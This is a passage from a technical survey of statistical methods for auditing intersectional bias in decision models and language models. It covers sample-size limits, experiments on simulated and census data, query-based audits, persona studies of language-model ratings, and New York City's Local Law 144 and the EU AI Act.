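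The same thing happens in practice. Herlihy and colleagues examined five commercial speech-recognition systems, which made the most errors for black men and the fewest for white women. Their regression moved the estimates for both groups towards the average. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) estimated the test scores of small groups of students and found that heavy pooling increased the error when the groups it borrowed from differed from the group of interest.

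One defense of these models is that an auditor can test whether the pattern holds. Herlihy and colleagues use F-tests, which compare how well a regression fits with and without extra terms. When they simulated decisions that depended on a combination of age and race, the test supported adding interaction terms (p = 0.002). When age and race had separate, additive effects, it didn't (p = 0.089). But the test also gave strong evidence of a nonexistent interaction in simulated data that depended only on how many diagnoses each patient had. A positive result is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that an interaction exists.

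The test also depends on counting speakers rather than recordings. The speech data contained 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. An analysis that treated the recordings as independent found an interaction between race and gender (p < 0.001). After averaging each speaker's recordings, Herlihy and colleagues found clear effects of race and of gender but no evidence of an interaction. They point out that 105 speakers may be too few to reveal one.

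Such a check works better when the interaction affects more people. Suppose the auditor samples 4,200 people, which is enough for the additive formula with ten attributes. If a combination of two attributes raises the approval rate by 5 points in half the population and lowers it by 5 in the other half, its coefficient is more than six standard errors from zero, and the auditor will almost certainly notice it. But a 50-point gap confined to one of the 1,024 cells changes each interaction coefficient by only 0.05 points, about a fifteenth of a standard error. The sample contains only about four members of that cell, and if the audited model rejects half of all applicants, even four rejections out of four are inconclusive. The auditor therefore has to find more members of the cell, whichever statistical model they use.

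## Experiments on simulated and census data

The formulas for sample size assume the worst case, so they often give numbers far larger than an audit would need. Experiments can show what happens with smaller, more realistic samples. The papers on the CVaR gap, Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD) and random histogram bars all include such experiments.

### Bias planted in a fifth of the cells

Monteiro Paes and colleagues simulated a population with ten yes-or-no attributes, which gives 1,024 cells. Their unfair model accepted 5% of people in a randomly chosen fifth of the cells and 50% in the rest. In different runs, each attribute applied to 10%, 30% or 50% of people. At 50%, all cells are equally common.

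The experiments compared the paper's test for the CVaR gap, which looks at pairs of people from the same cell, with a simple test for the worst-case gap. The simple test calculates the acceptance rate in every cell with at least one sampled person and reports a disparity if the largest gap from the overall rate exceeds a threshold.

Lowering a test's threshold produces more false alarms but fewer misses. To compare the tests fairly, the researchers varied the threshold, plotted the false alarm rate against the miss rate, and measured the area under the curve. An area of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An area of 0.2 means that a fair model looks worse than an unfair one in a fifth of random comparisons.

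| Test | How the auditor samples | Reported area |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case gap | At random | Above 0.3 at every sample size from 100 to 1,500 |
| CVaR gap | Any of the three sampling methods in the paper | Below 0.2 with 300 people |
| CVaR gap | Cells first, then people within them | Close to 0 with 100 people, if cells are equally common |

Bias in a fifth of the cells is the kind of disparity that the CVaR test was built to find, and this one is also very large. With equally common cells, the model accepts 41% of people overall, so the disadvantaged cells are 36 points below the average and the rest are 9 points above it. A simple pair test needs about 640 same-cell pairs to detect this with 5% error rates, which a random sample of about 1,150 people provides. Other patterns of bias require many more people:

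| Cells that the model treats differently | People needed for the pair test |
|---|---|
| A fifth of them, with 5% acceptance instead of 50% | about 1,150 |
| A tenth of them, with rates 10 points higher or lower | about 40,000 |
| One of them, with 5% acceptance instead of 50% | about 190,000 |

In the last case, the auditor would do better to estimate each cell's rate separately, which would reveal the affected cell from a sample of about 40,000 people.

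The worst-case test was also a weak baseline. When 300 people are spread over 1,024 equally common cells, about 260 cells have anyone in them, and about 224 of those have exactly one person. The acceptance rate in a one-person cell is always 0% or 100%, so the largest gap depends only on the model's overall acceptance rate, not on differences between cells. An auditor who cares about the worst-case gap could use the pair test here too, since any variation between cells means the worst-case gap isn't zero.

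### Results that are hard to reconcile

The results reported for equally common cells are hard to reconcile. The paper reports that the CVaR test has an area below 0.2 with 300 people under every sampling method, while the worst-case test never gets below 0.3. But it also describes the two tests as performing similarly on random samples of 512 people when cells are equally common. The second description is more plausible, because 300 people form only about 44 same-cell pairs in that population. The figure of 0.2 is easier to believe for a population where each attribute applies to 10% of people, because a sample of 300 then contains about 6,200 such pairs, many of them from one large cell.

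The near-perfect result with 100 people is also puzzling. The theorem for this sampling method uses two people from each selected cell, so 100 people would give 50 pairs, far fewer than 640. If the fair model in the comparison accepts 50% of people, even a test given both models' rates in advance, but not which cells were disadvantaged, would have an area of about 0.08. If the fair model accepts 41%, like the unfair one, the best possible area is about 0.25.

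The experiment may have sampled fewer cells and taken more people from each, which the paper's general definition of the method allows. Taking five people from each of 20 cells would lower the 0.08 to about 0.05. An auditor shouldn't assume 100 people are enough without repeating the simulation.

When some cells were much more common than others, sampling cells first did no better than random sampling in most comparisons with 512 people. Sampling cells in proportion to their weight raised to the power 2/3 worked best in these cases. When each attribute applied to 5% of people, this method kept false alarms below 10% if the auditor accepted a miss rate above 20%.

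The parameter α determines how small a fraction of subgroups the CVaR gap covers. In simulations of a population with 512 cells and samples of up to 4,096 people, errors became more common as α rose, as the theory predicts. The effect was strongest when the auditor sampled cells first. With 256 people, α made no difference because the sample was too small at any value of α. In these runs, the researchers set ε to 40% of the true CVaR gap, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

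The theorem is much less useful for predicting the number of people needed. For the planted bias, with α = 0.8 and a 1% chance of error, its constants would require about 38 million people if cells are sampled first. The simulations show that far fewer can be enough for a large, widespread disparity, but they provide little guidance on smaller ones.

### Ten comparisons of census data

Němeček and colleagues tested MSD on 2018 data from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey. Five of the ten comparisons divided Californians by an outcome, such as whether they earned more than $50,000. The other five each compared the populations of two states.

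| Comparison | People | Protected attributes | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California | 195,665 | 4 | 1,229 |
| Travel time to work, California | 172,508 | 6 | 47,339 |
| Moving home, California | 80,329 | 11 | 11.6 million |
| Employment, California | 378,817 | 11 | 18.4 million |
| Public health coverage, California | 138,554 | 12 | 56 million |
| Five pairs of states | 13,837 to 192,278 | 14 | 5.8 billion each |

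(The paper's text gives the smallest number of attributes as three, but its own list for the income comparison has four.)

The 14 attributes included sex, race, age, disability, citizenship and military service. The 13,837 people in the comparison of Hawaii and Maine can belong to at most 227 million of the 5.8 billion subgroups, so at least 96% are empty.

For each comparison, the researchers drew samples of five sizes, from 1,000 people up to the full dataset, and repeated each size with five random seeds. They calculated several distances and divided each result by the same method's average on the full data. If the full-data calculation hadn't finished, they used the next largest sample. A method that needs little data should give a value near 1 even for small samples.

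Estimates of MSD and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) settled quickly as the sample size grew, but estimates of total variation and the two Wasserstein distances did not. Total variation, which ranges from 0 to 1, often changed by about 0.3 between the smallest and largest samples. This fits the theory about sparsely filled cells.

In all but 13 of the 250 runs, the mixed-integer program for MSD found the worst subgroup and proved it was the worst within the limit of ten minutes per calculation. The 13 failures were on three datasets with many attributes and many people. Since a smaller sample gave nearly the same value, an auditor who runs out of time can often search part of the data instead. Matilla and colleagues include this option in their toolkit.

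The rule learners Ripper and BRCG also search for a single subgroup, but never found a larger discrepancy than the mixed-integer program did. Their results varied even on the full datasets, where every seed used the same people, so some of the variation must have come from the algorithms or the order of the data.

### A stable estimate can still be wrong

Every method's results approach 1 in this experiment because they are compared with the method's own answer on the largest sample. A measure that ignored the data and always returned the same number would therefore look perfectly stable. Němeček and colleagues acknowledge that the final values of total variation and the Wasserstein distances may still be far from the truth, and the same caution applies to MSD and MMD.

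The version of MMD used in the census experiment would quickly settle at about zero for the classifier that accepts only black men and white women. MMD's good performance in that experiment shows that single-attribute differences are easy to estimate, but not that MMD can find intersectional bias.

The comparisons may also have been easy for MSD. It was about 0.7 for Hawaii and Maine, and race alone could explain most of that, since more than 90% of people in Maine are white, compared with about a quarter in Hawaii. With 500 people from each state, an auditor can estimate that difference to within about 4 points. Finding a small gap in a narrow intersection is much harder, and the experiment doesn't show how often MSD would succeed at this.

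The theorem behind MSD gives a much weaker guarantee for samples this small. If each state contributes 500 people, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the 5.8 billion subgroups limit the error in MSD to about 33 points. With the full 13,837 people, the limit is about 9 points. The observed values settled with fewer samples than these limits suggest, as one would expect when a large subgroup dominates the result.

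The size of the smaller population also matters. The California–Wyoming dataset contains half of each state's records, 192,278 people in total. At least 189,400 of them are from California, so at most about 2,900 are from Wyoming. A simple random sample of 1,000 would include only about 15 people from Wyoming.

Němeček and colleagues conclude that MSD needs exponentially fewer samples than the other distances. The theorem supports such an advantage over total variation, but the experiment doesn't measure how the required sample size grows with the number of attributes. The comparisons with more attributes also involved different populations and outcomes. A better experiment would keep the population fixed, add one attribute at a time, and check each estimate against a known true value.

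MSD also varied more between seeds, relative to its average, than most of the other distances. Němeček and colleagues suggest that this is because MSD is a maximum, which can change when a different subgroup has the largest value. An auditor who needs to know which group is affected should therefore check that repeated samples give the same subgroup as well as a similar value.

### Random histogram bars

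Martinez Matilla and Marecek tested their method, which compares a random selection of histogram bars, on the Adult income dataset and on 2018 census data from all 50 states. They used two features from Adult and up to four from the census: income, education, travel time to work and employment status. They used sex as the only protected attribute in both datasets, so the experiment tested the effect of a larger histogram but not of more subgroups.

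The researchers first compared the complete histograms, then chose the margin Δ so that a known fraction of the bars violated it. They measured how often a random selection of bars included no violations. This happened much less often as the selection grew, and more often as violations became rarer. When one bar in a thousand violated the margin, the test failed more than half the time.

Adding features increased the error only slightly for a given fraction of violating bars. Martinez Matilla and Marecek say their theorem predicts this, but the simpler formula for the chance of missing every violation predicts it more directly, because that formula doesn't include the number of features.

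Drawing bars without repeats may explain the slight increase. With 100 draws and violations in 1% of the bars, the test misses every violation about 35% of the time in a histogram of 1,000 bars and 37% of the time in one of 100,000. Avoiding repeats helps more in the smaller histogram because 100 draws cover a tenth of its bars.

The good result for larger histograms depends on holding that fraction fixed. For an auditor who fixes Δ instead, the experiment with one violation in a thousand is more relevant than the nearly flat error rates.

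### Whether the comparison with Wasserstein-2 is fair

On Adult, Martinez Matilla and Marecek also compared their test with estimates of the Wasserstein-2 distance, which squares the distance each bit of probability has to move. They conclude that their method achieves a much lower error for a given number of samples, but the comparison isn't like for like.

The methods' errors measure different things. The histogram test gives a yes-or-no answer, and its error is the probability of a wrong pass. The error of a Wasserstein-2 distance estimate is how far it is from the true distance. A 10% chance of a wrong pass therefore can't be compared directly with a distance that is off by 10%.

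The sample count for the histogram test also includes only the bars checked. According to HumanCompatible's documentation, the reference histogram comes from the whole dataset. Adult has about 48,800 records, so an auditor who checks 50 bars has used data on tens of thousands of people, while one who estimates a Wasserstein distance from 50 people has used data on only those 50.

A fair comparison would use both methods to answer the same question with data from the same people, such as whether the distribution of features among women differs from the overall distribution by more than chance would explain. The histogram test would have to build its histogram from those data. It might still perform better, but the published experiment can't show whether it would.

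### From census data to small applicant pools

The census experiments on MSD all used at least 1,000 people, but an employer may have only a few hundred applicants for a job. Suppose an employer hires 20 of 400 applicants, and an auditor uses the same four attributes and 1,229 subgroups as in the income comparison. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees only that the estimated MSD between hired and rejected applicants is within about 66 percentage points of the true value. For the 195,665 Californians, the margin is below 2 points even if only 30% of them earn more than $50,000.

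These margins are cautious, but the problem remains even if the auditor tests just one group. If only 20 people are hired and about half are women, the usual 95% margin for women's share of hires is about 22 points either way, and choosing a different distance can't make up for the small sample.

Applicant pools also differ from census samples in ways that more data wouldn't fix. People choose where to apply, so a combination of attributes that is common in the census may be missing from a pool. Applicants may decline to state their race or disability. The Californian comparisons used real-life outcomes, such as income and employment, instead of a model's decisions, so they don't show how well MSD finds bias introduced by a model.

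In their 2026 paper, Němeček and colleagues accept that some subgroups have too little data to evaluate reliably, but see merit in evaluating the rest. Researchers could use existing census data to find out how many subgroups that leaves in a typical applicant pool. They could draw thousands of pools of 200 or 400 people, simulate a hiring model with a known disparity in one intersectional subgroup, and count how often each method detects the disparity and how often it flags a fair model as biased.

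## Audits that query the model directly

An employer that hired 20 people can't supply more hires for an audit, but an auditor who can send applications to the hiring model can make up as many applications as the audit needs. Testing one cell then takes 738 queries, however rare its members are in the population. The total cost still grows with the number of cells. If each query costs a tenth of a cent, testing all 1,024 cells of ten yes-or-no attributes costs about $2,200, and testing the million cells of 20 attributes costs about $3.7 million.

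Invented applicants also need qualifications, work histories and any other features the model uses. A cell's acceptance rate depends on these features, so the auditor learns the rate among real people only if the invented ones resemble them. Selecting applicants from a pool of real profiles avoids this problem, but the pool may contain few members of a rare cell.

### Querying where candidate models disagree

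Yan and Zhang reduce the number of queries by assuming that the auditor knows what kind of model the company uses, but not which one. Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose credit score reaches some cutoff, and scores run from 1 to 1,000. There are 1,001 possible cutoffs, including one that nobody reaches. If the model accepts an applicant with a score of 500, the cutoff is at most 500. Querying an applicant with a score of 900 would then add no information, because that applicant passes every remaining cutoff, but querying a score of 250 would eliminate about half of them. Ten queries chosen this way identify the cutoff. An auditor who knows how common each score is in each group can then calculate every group's acceptance rate without more queries.

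The general method works in rounds. In each round, the auditor takes a sample twice as large as the last one, queries only the people about whom the remaining models disagree, and discards every model that contradicts an answer. For two groups and M candidate models, the number of queries is at most of order

θ · ln M · ln(1/ε).

The disagreement coefficient, θ, measures the share of people about whom nearly correct models can disagree, relative to the models' error rate. In the credit example, a model that is wrong about at most 1% of people can differ from the true one only for the 1% just above the cutoff or the 1% just below it, so θ is 2. Reducing the tolerated error from 5 percentage points to 1 multiplies the 1/ε² term for random sampling by 25, but ln(1/ε) by only about 1.5.

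Rare groups add little to this bound. To measure a gap to within ε for a group with share p, the auditor needs a model that is wrong about at most a fraction pε of the population, so ln(1/ε) becomes ln(1/(pε)). For a group that makes up 1 in 1,024 people and an error of 5 points, the logarithm rises from about 3 to 10. With random sampling of the public, a group this rare would multiply the number of people needed by 1,024.

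The auditor can sometimes estimate the disparity without identifying the model. Yan and Zhang's best deterministic procedure stops once all the remaining models have nearly the same disparity. If those disparities range from 11 to 15 points, the auditor can report 13 and be off by at most 2.

These savings depend on the family of models being simple. For linear classifiers with m features, and groups whose features follow bell curves, Yan and Zhang prove that the minimum number of queries is of order min(m, 1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors. With 20 features and an error of 1 percentage point, that means 20 queries instead of 10,000, before constants. The auditor searches along one feature at a time for the point where the decision changes, which can require inputs far more extreme than any real applicant's. For richer families, the auditor can infer less about other people from past answers.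 Once the VC dimension reaches about 1/ε², there are populations for which no method does much better than random sampling. For an error of 2.5 percentage points, that threshold is 1,600, and large neural networks have VC dimensions far above it.

An accurate audit can also become outdated if the company changes its model. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate remains accurate for every model in the family that agrees with the answers already given. Suppose a group has 1,000 equally common kinds of member, and the family allows any pattern of decisions. An auditor who queries 500 of them at random will probably estimate the group's acceptance rate well. But the company could later change its decisions on the other 500 and shift the rate by up to 50 points without changing any answer the auditor received. To guarantee an error of at most 5 points after such a change,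 the auditor would have to query 900 of the 1,000.

### Queries with one person from every group

Companies may not want an auditor to reconstruct their models. Ajarra and Basu therefore let the auditor see only comparisons. Each query contains one person from each of K groups, and for every pair of groups i and j the reply gives

f_ij = h(x_i) − h(x_j),

where h is 1 if the model accepts a person and 0 if it rejects them. The average of f_ij over random queries is the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates. The auditor starts with every pattern of comparisons that a candidate model could produce, queries only when the remaining patterns disagree, and discards those that the reply contradicts.

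With probability at least 1 − δ, this method predicts the reply correctly for all but a fraction ε of random queries, which puts every gap within 2ε of its true value. The number of queries is at most of order

min{n, S · (1 + ln(n/S)) + ln(1/δ)}, where n = (V + ln(1/δ))/ε,

or simply n if S is larger than n. V is a version of the VC dimension for functions with more than two possible outputs. S, the star number, is the largest number of queries that the auditor might have to check one by one. For each of them, some candidate differs from the true pattern on that query alone, so skipping the query would leave that candidate in play. Ajarra and Basu also prove that, for small ε and δ, any such method needs at least on the order of max{V, min(S, 1/ε)} queries.

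Direct estimation takes on the order of K/ε² queries, each containing one person. With V = S = 20 and ε = δ = 0.05, the cross-group method needs about 150 queries, if the unspecified constants are close to 1. But with 1,024 cells, each query contains 1,024 people, so the model makes about 150,000 decisions. That is still far fewer than the 2.2 million decisions needed to estimate every cell's rate to within 5 points, which gives the same precision for gaps.

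But V can grow with the number of cells. If the lender sets a separate cutoff for each cell, V is at least 1,024, and for some populations the method needs about 820 cross-group queries, or 840,000 decisions. An auditor who can choose individual applicants needs only ten queries to find each cutoff, or 10,240 in all. The lower bound on cross-group queries is high because learning every comparison can be harder than measuring the gaps. It holds even for a population in which no two cells' acceptance rates differ by more than 0.1 points.

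The confidentiality benefit also shrinks as groups are added. Ajarra and Basu show that the reply to a query about K people has 2^K − 1 possible values, one fewer than the number of ways to accept or reject them. The reply hides the individual decisions only when the model accepts everyone in the query or rejects everyone. With 1,024 cells and a model that accepts some people and rejects others, almost every reply would reveal all 1,024 decisions.

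The paper proves that comparisons can be easier to learn than the model, but only in a special case with two groups, where each person can be paired in a query with only one particular member of the other group. According to the paper, the advantage disappears without this restriction. The paper's experiments used only two or four groups. After 1,000 queries, the method usually had a smaller error than direct estimation.

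Ajarra and Basu also consider a company that falsifies some replies to hide a disparity. Their auditor replaces each query with several similar ones and takes the most common reply. Suppose the company falsifies 10% of replies, and an honest reply to a similar query would differ from the honest reply to the original 5% of the time. By their formula, an audit of 100 queries then needs 33 similar queries for each original. If the company falsifies 40% of replies, the number rises to 847. Ajarra and Basu report little loss of accuracy at 40%, but their experiment drew the similar queries from sets of only 256, so it can't have followed the formula.

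### Ten thousand invented personas

Language models are too complex for an auditor to list the candidate models, but querying them is inexpensive. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) invented 10,000 Indian personas and asked language models to rate each one on 82 questionnaire items, about 820,000 requests per model. The prompt describes each persona in a brief scene, such as one at a ferry landing, that mentions six attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic class, religion, and caste or community. The items cover personality, anxiety and depression. For one item, the model rates how much it agrees that "This person is the life of the party."

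The audit looks for interactions, in which a combination of attributes changes the ratings by more or less than the sum of the separate effects. It tests pairs of attribute values, such as "transgender and queer". Of 971 possible pairs, the researchers excluded the 186 that combine caste with religion, because they had chosen each persona's religion to fit its caste. They also excluded 47 pairs that had fewer than 50 personas, which left 738.

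Rahul and colleagues show that a model can treat a combination of attributes worse than either attribute alone even when the attributes don't interact. Many audits mistakenly call such a combination intersectional. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims 4 points higher than Hindus on depression. If the effects add up, a Muslim woman's ratings are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from a Hindu man's. These audits would report an interaction because 5 is more than 3 or 4, although being Muslim has the same effect on the ratings of women and men.

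Rahul and colleagues propose a method called ADDIS, which first fits an additive model with a separate effect for each value of the six attributes. ADDIS then subtracts each persona's predicted ratings from its actual ratings and averages the differences over all personas that share a given pair of attribute values. The length of this average vector is the pair's residual distance, which is zero, apart from noise, when the effects of the two values simply add together.

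In the example, the additive prediction for a Muslim woman is 3 extra points of anxiety and 4 of depression. If her actual ratings are 1.5 points away from that prediction in any direction, the residual distance is 1.5. The usual criterion depends on the direction, because her distance from the Hindu man would rise from 5 to 6.5 points if the interaction is in the same direction as the combined effect, but only to about 5.2 if it is at right angles.

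### Separating interactions from chance

Auditors often test the usual criterion by shuffling the personas' identities and recalculating. Shuffling removes every effect of identity, so a pair can stand out from the shuffled data just because the model treats women differently from men.

ADDIS instead keeps each persona's predicted ratings and randomly reverses the sign of the difference between its actual and predicted ratings. An interaction shifts these differences in the same direction for everyone in a pair, so the reversals cancel it out but preserve the separate effects. ADDIS creates 2,000 such datasets and recalculates all 738 distances in each, adjusting for the greater noise in small pairs. It records the largest adjusted distance in each dataset and flags a pair in the real data only if its adjusted distance exceeds 95% of these maxima. Like a Bonferroni correction, this is meant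 to keep the chance of even one false flag at 5%.

The researchers tested both methods on 150 datasets that they built from real answers but without interactions, then planted interactions in the data:

| Method | False flags per dataset without interactions | Planted interactions found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual criterion, shuffled identities | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
| Usual criterion, ADDIS's sign reversals | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
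| ADDIS | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

The paper's main comparison, 32% with 84%, therefore pairs the usual criterion with a better test than auditors normally use. When identities are shuffled, the criterion finds more interactions, but almost all of its flags are false.

The comparison favours ADDIS in one respect, because the planted pairs were ones it had already flagged in real answers. The interactions were also large. When the researchers halved their size, ADDIS found about 38% of them, and at a fifth of the original size it found 4%.

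Real questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and rounding can create interactions. Suppose a model's underlying rating is 2.2, each of two attributes adds 0.2, and the model rounds to the nearest whole number. Either attribute alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. On rounded data, ADDIS raised at least one false flag in 20% of datasets, even when the researchers did not count flags for the strongest rounding-created interactions as false. When they did count them, it was 40%. The other published methods they tried did worse, with false flags in at least 73% of datasets. Still, a single pair flagged by ADDIS is weak evidence of an interaction in the model's underlying judgments.

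### What the audit found

Across 13 open models, the usual criterion with shuffled identities flagged an average of 52 pairs (7.1%) and ADDIS flagged 22 (3.0%). Both methods flagged only about nine of the same pairs. These figures use nine summary scores, such as extraversion and anxiety. When ADDIS used the individual answers, it flagged 55 pairs.

Pairs combining gender identity with sexual orientation accounted for fewer than 2% of the pairs tested but a third of the flags on the summary scores. ADDIS flagged "transgender and queer" and "transgender and heterosexual" in all 13 models. The effects were small in practical terms. In a typical model, queer transgender personas scored 0.28 points lower on anxiety than the additive prediction, on a scale from 0 to 21.

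These two pairs appeared again when the researchers tested five of the models on 5,000 new personas, but only about half of all flagged pairs did. The rest weren't necessarily false, because a sample half the size would miss some real interactions. The direction of an effect was less reliable than its existence. With the original wording, seven of 12 models assigned queer transgender personas less anxiety than predicted, but only five did with one new wording and one with another.

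### Changing two labels at a time

ADDIS flagged no pair involving caste in more than four models. The personas had 31 castes or communities and six classes, so each combination of caste and class had only about 54 personas, compared with about 833 for each combination of gender identity and orientation. This made the average rating for each caste and class combination about four times as noisy. ADDIS flagged poor working-class Dalits, members of castes historically treated as untouchable, in two of the 13 models on individual answers and in none on the summary scores.

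Counterfactual personas provide a more sensitive test. The researchers took one persona and created four versions, either Brahmin (traditionally the highest-ranking caste group) or Dalit, and either rich or poor working class. They kept everything else the same and calculated

(poor Dalit − rich Dalit) − (poor Brahmin − rich Brahmin).

The contrast is zero if caste and class have additive effects. The persona's age, religion and scene cancel out, which removes much of the noise. In all 13 models, the largest effect of a scene on individual answers was greater than the largest effect of an identity label. The contrast also combines the departures from additivity in four pairs, while ADDIS measures one pair at a time, so the effect can be larger as well as easier to measure.

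As a baseline, the researchers made small changes to age and class that they expected to interact little. The interaction between caste and class was larger than this baseline in 12 of the 13 models, with a median size of 2.10 compared with 0.47 for the baseline. Models typically rated poor working-class Dalits as more conscientious and less extraverted than would be expected from the separate effects of caste and class.

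Such a test covers only the labels that the auditor chooses, and there are 6,975 ways to choose two of 31 castes and two of six classes. An auditor who wanted to screen every combination of caste and class could instead invent more personas, even for rare combinations. The obstacle would be the number of queries, since giving each combination 833 personas would take about 155,000 personas and 12.7 million requests per model.

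### Too few usable answers

An audit can make many queries and still get few usable answers. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions that combined race with gender or with socioeconomic status. Some questions gave too little information to identify the person they asked about, so the correct answer was "unknown". The models usually chose it, which left few other answers to compare across subgroups. If a model answers "unknown" to 950 of 1,000 questions about a subgroup, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 19 percentage points for any rate calculated from the other 50.

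When the questions did contain enough information, models were more accurate for race and socioeconomic status if the correct answer matched a stereotype, but for race and gender, five of the six were more accurate if it contradicted one. Boufaied and colleagues also repeated the questions to see whether the answers changed. This measures a model's consistency, but it doesn't show how the model would treat the same subgroup in other situations.

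Rahul and colleagues identify other 2026 audits that rely on the usual criterion, covering hiring scenarios, medical questions and explanations for students. They didn't reanalyse the data from those audits, so their results cast doubt on the method but don't show that any particular finding was wrong.

### Pairs, harm and real users

ADDIS tests only pairs of attributes, so it can miss interactions among three or more. The six attributes have 13,680 possible combinations, which is more than the number of personas in the audit. Testing even 50 personas per combination would require 684,000 personas and 56 million requests per model. When the researchers planted a three-way interaction, ADDIS flagged pairs within it only if the effect was large.

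Rahul and colleagues emphasise that an interaction isn't the same as harm. If the separate effects of sex, age and disability added up to halve the approval rate of disabled women over 60, ADDIS would flag nothing. But it would flag a model that rated a subgroup as slightly more outgoing than predicted, whether or not that hurt anyone. An auditor concerned about unequal treatment still has to measure the gaps between subgroups.

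The personas also differ from real users. The researchers assigned every attribute independently except religion and caste, which produced combinations such as men described as lesbian. A model may react to the contradiction instead of the identities, although this doesn't explain the main findings on gender identity and orientation. The scenes also state every attribute, while a real user might mention one or none. An auditor would need to know how common each combination is and what people tell the model about themselves to estimate how often real users receive such treatment.

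## What legally required bias audits test in practice

Martinez Matilla and Marecek motivate their histogram test partly by writing that many regulatory frameworks require bias tests for all subgroups. This is partly true of New York City's law on hiring software, which requires auditors to check every combination of two attributes. It isn't true of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to look for bias but doesn't list the subgroups they have to test.

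### Every combination of two attributes

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to get an independent bias audit before using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. The audit must cover the sex, race and ethnicity categories of the EEO-1, the form employers use to report workforce demographics to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Employers must repeat the audit every year and publish a summary. Enforcement began in July 2023.

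*The Rules of the City of New York* set out the calculation. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor works out the percentage it selects in each category, then calculates

impact ratio = category's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected category.

If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The auditor calculates this ratio for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two, for a total of 23 categories. These are all the conjunctions of sex and race or ethnicity, apart from the whole population, but the law doesn't require testing any other attributes. Adding ten age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability would raise the number of categories to 791. Ten yes-or-no attributes would give 1,024 cells and 59,049 conjunctions.

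By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,365 people in each of the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity are enough to estimate all 23 categories' selection rates to within 5 percentage points at once. That is about 19,000 applicants if the combinations are equally common, but they rarely are. In the city's sample table, Native American women are 17 of 2,571 applicants, and with those shares the audit would need about 206,000 people to include 1,365 Native American women. A vendor with many clients might have data on that many people, but few employers would.

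When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the percentage of each category that scores above the median of all applicants. This measure can miss a disparity among the top candidates. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow bell curves centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 10 for men and 8 for women. Half of each sex scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 70, it interviews 2.3% of the men and 0.6% of the women, a ratio of 0.27.

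### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies software for recruiting and evaluating workers as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Developers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and use data that are sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant to be used on.

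The Act doesn't specify a measure of bias, a threshold, a sample size or which combinations of attributes to examine. EU employment directives cover six grounds: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. A developer who treated each as a yes-or-no attribute and tested every conjunction would have 728 subgroups, including 64 cells that each fix all six attributes. Another developer could read the same article as requiring six separate checks.

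Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to hiring tools from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

### An impact ratio for 41 applicants

Auditors and researchers often compare impact ratios with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although laws against discrimination still apply.

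The city's sample table shows how little a ratio can reveal about a small category. The tool selected 18 of 41 Native American applicants (43.9%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), who were the most selected category. The impact ratio is 0.85. Its uncertainty is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is approximately

√(1/18 − 1/41 + 1/412 − 1/797) = 0.18.

This gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.21, so the tool might select Native Americans anywhere from 40% less often to 21% more often than white people.

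With the same confidence, the auditor could conclude that the ratio was below 0.8 only if the tool had selected nine or fewer of the 41, and above 0.8 only if it had selected at least 23. Results from 10 to 22, which correspond to observed ratios from 0.47 to 1.04, are inconclusive. If the observed rates stayed at 43.9% and 51.7%, the auditor would need about 2,400 people in each of the two categories to show that the ratio was above 0.8.

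Comparing every category with the most selected one also makes fair tools look biased, because the highest of several rates is often high by chance. Suppose a tool selects half of each category on average, and the 14 combinations have the same sizes as in the city's table. By a rough calculation, at least one combination will have a ratio below 0.8 in more than nine out of ten audits.

The law doesn't require confidence intervals. The rules let employers use other data if they have too little for a "statistically significant" audit, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has set no specific requirement for statistical significance (*Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). The department describes the required calculations as a minimum, so auditors can add intervals or other measures.

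### Who disappears under the 2% rule

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The department added this exception after public comments, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, describe the exception as consistent with the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule.

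In the city's sample table, the exception would cover four of the 23 categories:

| Category | Applicants | Share | Impact ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native American, both sexes | 41 | 1.6% | 0.85 | 0.60 to 1.21 |
| Native American men | 24 | 0.9% | 0.88 | 0.56 to 1.37 |
| Native American women | 17 | 0.7% | 0.79 | 0.44 to 1.40 |
| Pacific Islander women | 32 | 1.2% | 0.90 | 0.61 to 1.31 |

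(The city's categories are "Native American or Alaska Native" and "Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander".)

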